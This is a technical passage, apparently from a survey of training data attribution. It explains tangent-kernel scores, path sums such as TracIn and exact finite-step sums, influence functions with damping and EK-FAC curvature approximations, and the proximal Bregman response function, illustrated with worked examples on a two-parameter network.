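The term "lazy" can mislead. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that one can define features that evolve even in this regime. Chou and colleagues also object to the split between lazy and feature-learning networks, because networks that all count as feature learners can change their representations in quite different ways. For attribution, the question that matters is whether the tangent kernel stays constant, because the linear formulas assume it does.

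### Tests as the kernel moves

Where the theory predicts lazy training, tangent-kernel scores agree closely with retraining. In *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Zhang and Zhang (2021) computed how deleting a single training example would change an infinitely wide network, then compared these predictions with the results of retraining finite-width networks. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation rose from 0.858 with 10,000 hidden units to 0.961 with 80,000. The networks had two layers, and only the first was trained, with a penalty that kept it close to its starting weights. Kernel movement during training may not be the only reason narrower networks did worse, because their random initial kernels also differ more from the infinite-width kernel.

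The initial kernel performs less well on ordinary networks. Tsai and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on pairs of classes and computed tangent kernels at the start, midpoint and end of training. They weighted the examples in the same way each time, deleted those that most opposed a prediction, up to 10 percent of the training data, and retrained. The table gives the average rise in the prediction.

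| Kernel | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Toxic comments | News stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel, start | 3.18 | 1.35 | 0.63 | 1.81 |
| Tangent kernel, midpoint | 3.63 | 2.67 | 1.90 | 2.54 |
| Tangent kernel, end | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Last-layer features, end | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |

If the kernel had stayed constant, the first three rows would be the same. On the digits they differ by no more than the margin of error, but on the photographs the final kernel does more than twice as well as the initial one. Even the last layer's learned features beat the initial tangent kernel on the photographs and both text tasks. The full tangent kernel at the end of training does better still on those three tasks, so the earlier layers' gradients add useful information, but only after the network has learned its features.

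*TRAK* found a similar pattern with a larger network. With 100 networks, the LDS rose from 0.100 when training stopped after one pass through CIFAR-10 to 0.204 after five passes, 0.265 after ten and 0.308 after 25. Linearising at the trained parameters therefore captures much of what linearising near the start would miss. But it still assumes that retraining from scratch without some of the data would leave the features unchanged.

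The newest test that comes close to varying feature movement is in Sun and Valaee (2026), who trained a fully connected network on 10,000 images of the digits 3 and 8 with a penalty on the distance from its starting parameters. A stronger penalty kept the network closer to its linearisation and made the estimated effects of deletion match retraining better, but it also lowered test accuracy. The improvement can't be credited to lazier training alone, because a stronger penalty also reduces leverage, which by itself makes influence estimates more accurate.

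None of these experiments varies only how far the features move, because width, training time and the penalty each change something else that affects attribution. A cleaner test would be to train the same network on the same data at several values of Geiger and colleagues' output scale α, measure how far the kernel moves at each value, and compare the predicted removal effects with those found by retraining.

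## Sums along the training path

The tangent kernel changes as a network learns its features, so the kernel at any single moment only partly explains how the training examples produced an output. Path methods follow the kernel throughout training and add up each example's effect on the output at every step. This sum is exact even if the features change completely.

### The path identity

The derivation is simplest for gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the steps are infinitely small and the parameters θ move continuously down the gradient. In a short time dt, example i shifts the parameters by −ℓ_i′ g(x_i) dt. The output at x changes by the dot product of this shift with g(x), which is −ℓ_i′ K(x, x_i) dt. Adding up the examples gives

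df(x)/dt = −Σ ℓ_i′ K_t(x, x_i)

where K_t is the tangent kernel at time t. Integrating over the whole run gives

f_T(x) = f_0(x) + Σ c_i(x), with c_i(x) = −∫ ℓ_i′ K_t(x, x_i) dt

Here f_0 is the output of the untrained network and c_i(x) is the contribution of example i. An example contributes a lot if the network fits its label badly while the kernel links the example strongly to x.

Unlike the representer theorem, this identity doesn't require training to reach a stationary point. The gradients cover every layer, so the sum also includes each example's effect on the features. If the loss includes a penalty of ½λ|θ|², the sum gains a term −λ∫ θ · g(x) dt, which can't be attributed to any example. If training uses random batches, an example contributes only at the steps that use it.

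### Domingos's theorem

A kernel machine is a model of the form Σ a_i K(x, x_i) + b, which compares a new input x with each stored training example x_i. Domingos (2020) put the path identity into this form in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. Here K is the path kernel, ∫ K_t(x, x_i) dt, where K_t is the tangent kernel at time t, and a_i is the average of −ℓ_i′ over training, weighted by K_t. Domingos concluded that a network's weights are effectively a superposition of its training examples. He also questioned whether deep learning discovers new representations, since on this view gradient descent only selects from features that the architecture already provides.

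The main objection is that a_i depends on the test input, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has the same coefficients for every input. Suppose training lasts two units of time, and an example has a residual of 2 in the first unit and 0.5 in the second. Its tangent kernel with test input A is 1 in the first unit and 3 in the second, and with test input B it is 3 and then 1. The path kernel is 4 in both cases, but the example contributes 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 to the output for A and 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5 to the output for B. Dividing by the path kernel gives coefficients of 0.875 and 1.625, so the path kernel alone doesn't determine how much the example contributed.

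Domingos acknowledges this dependence in a remark. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find it hard to interpret and point out that only the rate of change of the output is exactly a kernel machine. The tangent kernel between two different inputs can also change sign during training, so the path kernel can be zero when the contribution isn't, and then a_i doesn't exist. Keeping c_i(x) as a single integral is safer for attribution.

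The claim about representations doesn't follow either. The architecture fixes the formula for the gradients, but their values depend on parameters that change during training, so feature learning appears as a change in the kernel. Courtois and colleagues trained networks to fill in outlines, a task with a simple exact rule. A standard image network scored almost 100 percent but failed on shapes too unlike its training data, as one might expect of a model that interpolates between stored examples. On a one-dimensional version of the task, however, a small network designed so that it could represent the rule learned it. After training on inputs with 10 nonzero entries, it had an error of about one in ten million on inputs with 20. The path identity holds for both networks, so it can't show which will generalise.

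### Exact sums for finite steps

Real training takes finite steps, and the gradient at the test input changes during each one. Multiplying the gradients at the start of the step therefore gives only an approximation to the change in the output. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, remove the error by treating the two gradients differently. The training gradients stay fixed at their values from the start of the step, because those values determined the step. The test gradient is averaged along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. With a learning rate of η, example i's contribution at one step is

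−η ℓ_i′ (ḡ(x) · g(x_i))

where ḡ(x) is that average. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, these contributions add up to the exact change in output, however large the step.

In the two-parameter network without a penalty, training starts at a = b = 1 with a learning rate of 0.05. The residuals at the two training points are 2 and 1, and the first step moves both weights to 1.2. The output at x = 1 rises from 1 to 1.44. With the test gradient at the start of the step, (1, 1), each point gets 0.20, which leaves 0.04 of the increase unexplained. If we instead use the average test gradient over the step, (1.1, 1.1), each point gets 0.22, and the total matches the increase of 0.44.

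The straight line is a convention. Bell and colleagues note that other routes between the same two sets of weights, such as changing one parameter at a time, also reproduce the output. These routes can divide the output differently among the training examples. If one example had caused the whole change in a and another the whole change in b, the straight line would split the extra 0.04 equally between them. Changing a before b would give all of it to the second example.

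Bell and colleagues also obtain a single kernel with constant coefficients for classifiers trained with cross-entropy. They treat the log-probabilities as the outputs, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's output is always −1. They also set the readout's starting weights to zero, so the untrained network gives the same output for every input. This answers the objection to Domingos's coefficients, but the information about how well the network fits each example has moved into the kernel. The kernel still comes from one training run, and deleting an example would change it.

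The exact sum takes a lot of computation because one has to save the parameters at every step, recompute every training example's gradient there, and evaluate the test gradient at many points along each line. Bell and colleagues used 100 points per step on a small artificial dataset and 200 on handwritten digits, and every training step used all the data. On the digits, using a single point per step did not reproduce the network's predictions accurately.

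*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the exact sum to random batches and to AdamW, the optimiser that trains most large language models, with a separate term for weight decay. AdamW averages recent gradients, so an example's gradient continues to contribute for some steps after its batch. It also divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of that parameter's gradients. The extended sum takes these divisors as given, so if an example's large gradient shrinks the steps that other examples cause, the sum doesn't assign that effect to the example.

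The extended sum reproduced every classification by three small networks when it used 100 points per step, but it matched only 75 percent of a small transformer's answers with 10 points. Computing the scores for two models took about 20 hours on a high-end processor, while all the training and retraining had taken less than 5 hours on part of an older one. Eichin and colleagues reduced the computation for a language model with 1.7 billion parameters by using only 37 checkpoints and simulating one update at each. The sum reproduced the resulting loss changes to within about 0.01 percent on average, but this result covers only those isolated updates, not the full run.

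Another way to handle finite steps is to describe only the average output over random batches. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) prove versions of Domingos's formula for this average under several common optimisers, including Adam. The error is proportional to the learning rate, and the proof requires smooth networks, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

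### TracIn

TracIn replaces the sum over every training step with a sum over a few saved checkpoints. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) start from an ideal case in which each step uses one example. They credit that example with the entire fall in test loss during the step, and the scores add up exactly to the total fall over training. But this requires evaluating the test input at every step, so one would have to choose the test inputs before training.

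The practical version, already used in the comparisons of layers, needs only the gradients of the training and test losses at the saved checkpoints:

score = Σ η_k ℓ_i′ ℓ_test′ K_k(x, x_i)

where k runs over the checkpoints. This is the path sum for the test loss instead of the output, so a positive score means that the example lowers the loss. The formula assumes that training used each example once between checkpoints. It adds several errors to the exact sum.

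- **Finite steps.** The formula uses the test gradient at one point instead of its average along the step. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, the estimated and actual loss changes at each step had a correlation of 0.978, so this error was small.
- **Missing steps.** Pruthi and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full sum than the last checkpoint did. Checkpoints from periods when the loss fell quickly were more useful than the same number at even intervals.
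- **The optimiser.** The formula assumes plain gradient steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, identify the mismatch with AdamW as the main way in which such formulas misrepresent the actual training procedure. Their measurements concern a related method that follows a removal through later steps.
- **Missing layers.** Many applications use only the last layer's gradients, which leaves out the push on the features.

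Using fewer checkpoints makes TracIn better at estimating an example's usual influence across training runs, though less accurate for any one run. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that ideal TracIn almost always gives identical examples different scores, because training uses them at different steps. The checkpoint version gives them the same score, which is closer to the average over random training orders.

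Researchers often use only the final checkpoint, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes, because each additional one takes more computation. Two 2025 comparisons of attribution methods, *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, did this. A poor result for TracIn in such a comparison is weak evidence against path sums, since a single checkpoint contains no information about the path. *Traceprop* (2026) instead suggests compressing and storing the gradients that training computes anyway, so that attribution doesn't need another pass through the data.

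Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by using it to find wrong labels. They mislabelled 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked every training image by its TracIn score for its own loss. The first 20 percent of the ranking contained more than 80 percent of the wrong labels, while the same share of the rankings from influence functions and representer values contained less than half. Like the earlier label-cleaning tests, this one doesn't measure the effect of removing examples, and all three methods used only the last layer.

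### Contributions that grow without limit

We can compute the exact path contributions by hand for the two-parameter network f(x) = abx, trained by gradient flow on (1, 3) and (2, 3) without a penalty. Let a and b start equal and very close to zero. They stay equal, so the tangent kernel is always 2pxx′, where p = ab is the slope. The residuals are 3 − p and 3 − 2p. At x = 1, the two points push the output up at rates of

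point 1: 2p(3 − p)

point 2: 2p(6 − 4p)

The slope therefore rises at a rate of 2p(9 − 5p). Dividing each point's rate by this total gives its share of each small rise in p, which is (3 − p)/(9 − 5p) for point 1 and (6 − 4p)/(9 − 5p) for point 2. Integrating these shares from 0 to p gives

c₁ = 0.2p + 0.24 ln(9/(9 − 5p))

c₂ = 0.8p − 0.24 ln(9/(9 − 5p))

These contributions always add up to p, the network's output at x = 1. When p reaches 1.6, the logarithm is ln 9 = 2.197, and the contributions are 0.847 and 0.753. When p reaches 1.799, the logarithm is ln 1800 = 7.496, and the contributions are 2.159 and −0.360. Because p approaches 1.8 but never reaches it, the logarithm grows without limit and the gap between the contributions keeps widening.

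This happens because the network can't fit both labels. At a slope of 1.8, the residuals are 1.2 and −0.6. Point 1 still contributes 4.32 to the output per unit of time, and point 2 contributes −4.32. These contributions cancel, so the network stops changing, but each point's total keeps growing in magnitude. Training for twice as long would give almost the same network but very different totals.

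The path contributions also fail to settle for an unpenalised linear readout f(x) = wx that starts at zero, so feature learning isn't the cause. The readout's rates are 3 − w and 6 − 4w, which are the network's rates without the common factor of 2p. Each point therefore has the same share of every small rise in slope as it does in the network, and the contributions at any given slope are identical. Adding a penalty doesn't solve the problem either. With a penalty of 1, the network settles at a slope of 1.6, where the points still contribute 4.48 and −1.28 per unit of time and the penalty contributes −3.2. The first two numbers are the tangent-kernel contributions from the previous section. With squared error, the path contributions settle if the network comes to fit every label exactly, because the residuals then shrink to zero.

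A training point's rate at the last checkpoint can differ in sign from its contribution over the whole run. If the unpenalised run stops at a slope of 1.6, point 2 is pushing the output down at the last checkpoint, but its total contribution is +0.753 because it pushed the output up until the slope passed 1.5.

### Why the sum need not predict removal

To compare these contributions with removal effects, we start both weights at 0.1, which changes the contributions by less than 0.01. We then retrain without one point, from the same starting weights and for the same length of time.

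| Slope when the original run stops | Contribution of point 1 | Contribution of point 2 | Effect of deleting point 1 | Effect of deleting point 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | +0.85 | +0.75 | −0.91 | −1.49 |
| 1.799 | +2.16 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −1.24 |
| Approaching 1.8 | Rises without limit | Falls without limit | −0.30 | +1.20 |

At a slope of 1.6, subtracting point 2's contribution would lower the output by 0.75, but deleting the point lowers it by twice as much. The rest of the drop comes from point 1, whose contribution falls from about 0.84 to 0.10. Without point 2, the weights grow more slowly, so the tangent kernel stays small and point 1 has little effect in the time available. At a slope of 1.799, point 2 has a negative contribution, yet deleting it still lowers the output. Deleting it raises the output only after much longer training.

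The linear readout has the same contributions but responds differently to deletion. Stopping it at a slope of 1.6 and retraining without point 2 for the same time lowers the output by only 0.53. Point 1's contribution rises from 0.85 to 1.07, because the slope rises more slowly without point 2 and leaves point 1 with a larger residual. In both models, deletion changes the remaining example's loss derivatives. In the network it also changes the kernel, and here that effect is large enough to make point 1's contribution fall instead of rise.

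Given a rule for dividing each step among the training examples, an exact path sum fully accounts for one run. It holds the rest of that run fixed, while retraining without an example produces a new run. Some researchers prefer to measure contributions within a single run. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) describes TracIn as crediting the actual work done during training. Pruthi and colleagues argue that removal is the worse measure when the data contain near-copies, because these can hide each other's effects. That is a good reason to use contributions for sharing credit, but not for deciding what to delete.

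An exact sum can also predict poorly on larger networks. Eichin and colleagues computed the LDS of their exact scores for a classifier of cats and dogs, using random halves of the training data. The exact scores reached 0.06, while TracIn and a single-model version of TRAK each reached 0.05. Noise between runs is probably not the main reason these values are so low, since Vary and colleagues' estimate for a different CIFAR-10 classifier implies that a perfect method could still reach about 0.48. On handwritten digits, the exact scores did best when the subsets left out only about one example in a thousand, but TRAK beat them at every other subset size. Deleting so little data changes the rest of the run least, which may be why a record of the original run was most useful there.

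## Influence functions at the end of training

Unlike path sums, which describe one training run as it happened, influence functions need only the final model. They estimate how its output would change if one example had a different weight in the loss. Earlier sections applied them to a readout on fixed features and to a linearised network. The same formula can be applied to all the parameters of a real network, but real networks rarely meet the conditions under which it predicts the result of retraining.

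### Implicit differentiation

Let L(θ) be the training loss, ℓ_i(θ) the loss on example i, and q that example's weight, which is 1 in ordinary training. If training has converged, the gradient is zero:

∇L(θ) + (q − 1)∇ℓ_i(θ) = 0

For each q, the trained parameters are a solution of this equation. We usually can't write the solution down, but we can still find its derivative. The implicit function theorem states that if the Hessian H has an inverse, there is exactly one solution near the trained parameters for each q close to 1, and it moves smoothly with q. Raising q by dq adds ∇ℓ_i dq to the gradient. The parameters must then move by an amount dθ that makes H dθ cancel the addition, so

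dθ/dq = −H⁻¹∇ℓ_i

Multiplying by the output's gradient g(x) gives the influence function:

df(x)/dq = −ℓ_i′ (g(x) · H⁻¹g(x_i))

As before, the estimated effect of removing a training example is the negative of this derivative. Because θ includes every layer, the derivative covers both the readout route and the feature route.

Four premises connect this estimate to actual retraining:

- Training has reached a point where the gradient is zero.
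- The Hessian at that point has an inverse.
- Retraining leads to the solution near the old parameters, and not to some other minimum. A strongly convex loss guarantees this because it has only one minimum.
- The change in weight is small enough for a straight line to describe its effect.

The two-parameter network with a penalty of 1 satisfies the first three premises if retraining starts from the old weights. The influences calculated earlier from its Hessian, [[9, 7], [7, 9]], were +0.28 for point 1 and −0.08 for point 2, so the estimated removal effects at x = 1 are −0.28 and +0.08. Lowering a training point's weight in stages shows where the fourth premise fails.

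| Weight left on the point | Point 1, estimated | Point 1, actual | Point 2, estimated | Point 2, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.028 | −0.029 | +0.008 | +0.009 |
| 0.5 | −0.14 | −0.156 | +0.04 | +0.067 |
| 0 | −0.28 | −0.35 | +0.08 | +0.40 |

For a small change, both estimates are nearly exact. For a full deletion, the estimate for point 2 is five times too small, mainly because the point has high leverage. A Newton step with the Hessian of the remaining data gives −0.32 and +0.46, which is closer for both points.

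### Damping

Without the penalty, the second premise fails too, because the loss is flat along the curve ab = 1.8. At a = b = √1.8 the Hessian is [[9, 9], [9, 9]], whose determinant is 81 − 81 = 0. The loss of a large network has many flat directions. If training stops early, the Hessian can also have directions of negative curvature.

The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + μI for some small positive μ. Bae and colleagues show that this is the same as adding ½μ|θ − θ̂|² to the loss during retraining, where θ̂ denotes the trained parameters. The damped estimate therefore describes retraining with a penalty for moving away from the old model. In a direction with curvature c, damping multiplies the estimated shift by c/(c + μ). If μ is 0.01, damping removes about 1 percent of the shift in a direction with curvature 1 and 91 percent in a direction with curvature 0.001.

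The choice of the damping μ can matter a great deal. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) raised it from 0.0001 to 0.01 in one experiment and tripled the LDS. The best value varied with the dataset, the model and how far the method compressed the gradients. TRAK did badly with 8,192 projected features and little damping, but with enough damping, more features gave better scores. Tuning μ by comparing predictions with retrained models takes the computation that influence functions are meant to save. Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a way to choose μ without retraining, which worked well on several standard benchmarks.

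### Kronecker-factored curvature

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so inverting it directly is impractical. The formula needs only the product of the inverse with one vector, so one can compute H⁻¹g(x) once for a test input and take its dot product with every training gradient. Iterative solvers approximate H⁻¹g(x) without storing the Hessian, but they may need thousands of steps. The main alternative is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which stores a compressed matrix that is easy to invert. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) examines the approximations behind EK-FAC separately.

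The first is to use the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. This drops the Hessian term that multiplies the network's own curvature by the loss derivatives. The two matrices therefore agree closely if the network fits every example well or behaves almost linearly. The second is to set to zero every entry that links two layers. In the two-parameter network, a and b are separate layers, so this removes the off-diagonal entries.

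| Matrix | Delete point 1 | Delete point 2 | Delete one of three copies of (1, 3), penalty 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | −0.28 | +0.08 | −0.78 |
| Gauss-Newton | −0.264 | +0.075 | −0.28 |
| Gauss-Newton, layers separate | −0.50 | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Retraining | −0.35 | +0.40 | −0.67 |

Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix makes little difference for the first two columns but removes most of the effect for the vanishing feature. The Hessian for that feature is [[9, −5], [−5, 9]], and its negative off-diagonal entries reflect how a weaker feature leads to a weaker readout and vice versa. In the Gauss-Newton matrix, those entries are +2. Separating the layers causes a different error. For point 1, it adds the readout's response with the feature held fixed, 0.249, to the feature's response with the readout held fixed, also 0.249. This counts the full adjustment once for each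 layer, although the layers share it in joint training.

The third approximation compresses the block for each layer. The gradient for a weight is the input to that weight multiplied by the derivative of the network's output with respect to the unit the weight feeds into. K-FAC, the version without the eigenvalue correction, treats these two factors as independent across examples, so it needs only one matrix for the inputs and one for the derivatives. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means two matrices of a million entries each instead of one with a trillion.

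K-FAC's independence assumption can make its curvature estimate badly wrong. Suppose a single weight has an input of 1 and a slope of 3 on one example, and an input of 3 and a slope of 1 on another. The average squared gradient is 9, but K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 5, by the average squared slope, also 5, and gets 25. EK-FAC measures the curvature along each of K-FAC's directions from the actual gradients, which gives 9 here, but it can't correct the directions themselves.

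Hong and colleagues tested these approximations on fully connected networks trained on 1,617 small images of digits, varying the depth, width and length of training. More accurate approximations consistently gave better influence scores, and K-FAC's wrong curvature values caused most of the error. EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction is therefore probably worth its small extra computation, though these networks were tiny. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models.

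### The early failures

In 2017, Koh and Liang showed that influence estimates could match retraining for a deep convolutional network with only 2,600 parameters. In *Influence functions in deep learning are fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi tested a wider range of deep networks and found that accuracy varied with the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay, the method for inverting the Hessian and the choice of test input. Errors were larger in deep networks and in those trained without weight decay. Because agreement with retraining was so poor, researchers often judged influence functions for some years afterward by how well they found corrupted labels.

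In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined five doubtful assumptions behind influence functions. They found that most could be repaired, but one limits what influence functions can predict. When training continues with and without an example, the two sets of parameters drift apart, so the influence estimate loses its predictive power over time. This happened even when training involved no randomness, and they showed it on BERT and ResNet models.

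### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues asked which premise was responsible. For each network, they deleted one training example at a time and built a chain of models running from full retraining to the influence estimate, changing one thing at each link:

1. Start retraining from the trained weights instead of the original random ones (the warm-start gap).
2. Add the penalty on distance that damping implies (the proximity gap).
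3. Replace the training loss with one that the current model already minimises, so that the result no longer includes the effect of simply training for longer (the non-convergence gap).
4. Replace the network and the loss with local approximations (the linearisation error).
5. Solve the resulting equations with an iterative solver (the solver error).

The table gives the average distance between the training-set outputs of neighbouring models in the chain. Outputs differ in scale between tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

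| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fully connected, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| VGG13, digits | 7.39 | 4.87 | 8.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
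| Transformer, news text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

The first three parts account for nearly all of the disagreement in every neural network in the table. Bae and colleagues call them "gaps" rather than errors because each is a difference between the answers to two different questions about the data. The linearisation error is small partly because the comparison deletes a single example and penalises movement away from the trained model. This error rose sharply when they deleted larger groups of examples, so the table isn't evidence that networks respond linearly to big changes in their data.

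Further tests on a fully connected network support this account. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, wider layers reduced the linearisation error, and stronger weight decay reduced every part. Stronger damping reduced the last two parts but increased the proximity gap. Bae and colleagues saw no strong effect of depth, unlike Basu, Pope and Feizi.

### The proximal Bregman response function

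The model at the third link is what Bae and colleagues say influence functions really estimate. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It changes the fit on one example while keeping the network close to the trained model, both in its parameters and in its predictions. To delete example i, one minimises

Σ D_j(f(x_j), f̂(x_j)) − ε ℓ_i + ½μ|θ − θ̂|²

where f̂ is the trained network, and ε is 1 for a full deletion. The Bregman divergence D_j measures how much the loss on example j rises above its tangent line at the old prediction. For squared error, it is half the squared change in the prediction, so the old predictions take the place of the labels. The middle term pushes the network to fit example i worse.

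At the trained parameters, each D_j is zero and has zero slope. The trained model therefore minimises the objective when ε is 0, even if training stopped early. The zero slope also removes the network's own curvature from the objective's Hessian, leaving the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. So the derivative of the PBRF with respect to ε is exactly the damped Gauss-Newton influence estimate. This reading is now standard. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the answer to the original derivation's unrealistic premises, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) relies on it to weight the examples used to steer a model's activations.

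Influence estimates track the PBRF. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.99 for a fully connected network and for AlexNet, 0.77 for VGG13, 0.76 for ResNet-20 and 0.52 for the small convolutional network LeNet. For the same five networks, the estimates' correlations with the results of retraining from the original initialization were between −0.08 and 0.12.

That agreement is useful for some questions about a finished model. The PBRF suits someone who wants to know which training examples the model is most sensitive to, or which ones to revisit to change one prediction without disturbing the rest. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10 percent of a set of digits and ranked each example by its effect on its own loss. Checking the top 20 percent of the PBRF ranking found over 80 percent of the wrong labels, and influence functions also did much better than random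 checking. Schioppa and colleagues corrected a trained model's wrong predictions with only a few fine-tuning steps on influential examples.

The PBRF poorly predicts how a model would have turned out without some of its training data, which is the relevant question in a copyright dispute or when tracing how a capability arose. If the remaining examples would no longer sustain a feature, as in the three-copies example, retraining eliminates it. The PBRF penalises any change in the model's predictions on those examples, so it tends to preserve the feature.

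### Further training from the final model

An outside auditor may have the final model and the training data but not the original training procedure or any checkpoints. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard for this situation, which is to continue training from the final model twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and subtract the first output from the second. Averaging over several batch orders reduces the noise. The subtraction matters because more training changes an unconverged model even when no example is removed.

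Bae and colleagues tried a similar two-run comparison. On four datasets, its rank correlation with influence estimates was 0.52 to 0.75, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for a single warm-start run and 0.71 to 0.88 for the PBRF.

We can compare these targets on the two-parameter network trained without a penalty and stopped early, when its weights are equal and its slope is 1.6. With μ = 1, the matrix is [[9, 8], [8, 9]], the same as for the penalised network.

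| Change in output at x = 1 | Delete point 1 | Delete point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Damped Gauss-Newton influence | −0.26 | +0.08 |
| PBRF, full deletion | −0.32 | +0.31 |
| Continue training to convergence without the point | −0.10 | +1.40 |
| The same, minus the change from continuing with all the data | −0.30 | +1.20 |
| Retrain from weights of 0.1 for the original training time | −0.91 | −1.49 |

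For point 2, even the sign of the effect depends on when the point is deleted. Deleting it from the start slows the feature's growth, so the output is lower when training stops. Deleting it at the end lets the model fit point 1, so the output rises. An influence function uses only the final model, which contains no record of how slowly the feature grew early in training.

Wei and colleagues show that several methods approximate further training. If the further training is very short, the effect of leaving out an example is proportional to the dot product of its loss gradient with the test gradient, which is TracIn with only the final checkpoint. Adding the curvature gives influence functions. Wei and colleagues' derivation doesn't assume that the loss is convex or that the model has converged. For an unconverged model, it adds a correction for the movement that further training causes, which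 existing methods usually omit.

Wei and colleagues compared eight methods with the results of actual further training on tabular data, images and text. Gradient dot products sometimes agreed well with those results at first, but the agreement decayed as training continued. Influence functions agreed more steadily, but never as well as the dot products did at their best, which surprised them. The table above suggests why the amount of further training matters. Right after the stop, deleting point 1 has 3.5 times the effect of deleting point 2, as the gradients predict. At convergence, deleting point 2 has four times the effect of deleting point 1. Anyone who uses further training as the standard therefore has to specify how much.

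### Influence on the distribution of runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer another explanation for the poor agreement with retraining. They argue that an attribution method should predict how the distribution of trained models changes, not the result of each run. They describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than broken, because deleting one example from a large dataset shifts that distribution so slightly that it takes many runs to detect the change.

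Influence functions can also be derived by unrolling, without assuming a single minimum. Unrolling follows the effect of a tiny change in one example's weight through every step of a training run. If the learning rate falls suitably and the run settles at a local minimum, the resulting shift in the parameters converges to the influence function plus a part that lies in directions with zero curvature. This requires, among other things, that the example's gradient has no component in those flat directions. If the run settles at a saddle point, the shift diverges.

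On a task of predicting concrete strength, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training. Leaving out the flat directions did little harm because they had little effect on the outputs.

A second derivation treats the trained parameters as a random sample from a distribution that makes low-loss parameters more likely. When nearly all the probability lies at the global minima, shifting each sample by its own influence function gives the best small adjustment towards the distribution for the reweighted data. So one can train several models on the full data, shift each one, and treat the results as approximate samples of models trained without a given example.

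Both results concern movement within a minimum. Suppose 60 of 100 runs learn a feature and output 1, while the other 40 miss it and output 0. If deleting an example lowers the number that learn it to 55, the average output falls by 0.05. Yet each run's influence function could be zero, because the minimum each run originally reached has not moved. Averaging influence functions over many runs misses this kind of effect, which can be important if an example affects whether a feature forms.

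### More accurate inverse-Hessian products

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, found that computing influence functions more accurately helps to predict retraining, which it might not have done if influence functions have the wrong target. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC estimate and improves it with an iterative solver, using EK-FAC again to even out the differences in curvature that make ordinary solvers slow. The solver usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

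The tests used 100 random halves of the training data, with several seeds for each half. They covered regression, image classifiers and the language model GPT-2, which alone required 1,000 fine-tuning runs. ASTRA and EK-FAC used the same damping, so they differed only in how accurately they computed the inverse. ASTRA raised the LDS in almost every setting. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many settings with a single model, and often 0.6 when averaged over several models. The largest gain was for the convolutional network ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the averaged scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. This is probably because ASTRA corrects for the extra assumptions EK-FAC makes about convolutional layers.

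Scores of 0.5 to 0.6 are compatible with the near-zero correlations in Bae and colleagues' retraining tests, because deleting half the data has a much larger effect than deleting one example, and averaging over seeds removes much of the noise. The difference between the results supports the view that noise caused part of the early failures.

Much of the gain comes from directions of low curvature. Stopping an ordinary solver after J steps of size α has nearly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. With steps of size 0.1, stopping after 100 steps adds 0.1, which removes about 90 percent of the shift in a direction with curvature 0.01. When Wang, Nguyen and colleagues discarded low-curvature directions on two image datasets, the LDS dropped substantially. Some poor results for influence functions may therefore come from solvers that stopped too soon. Less damping isn't always better,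 though, because errors in the curvature estimate also have their largest effect in low-curvature directions.

### Sampling instead of inverting

Another way to avoid a bad inverse of the Hessian is to estimate influence without inverting it. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the parameters to sample settings near the trained model, with low-loss settings more likely than high-loss ones. It records the test output and the loss on each training example for every sample. An example's Bayesian influence is the negative of the covariance between its loss and the test output, so the influence is positive if the loss tends to fall when the output rises.

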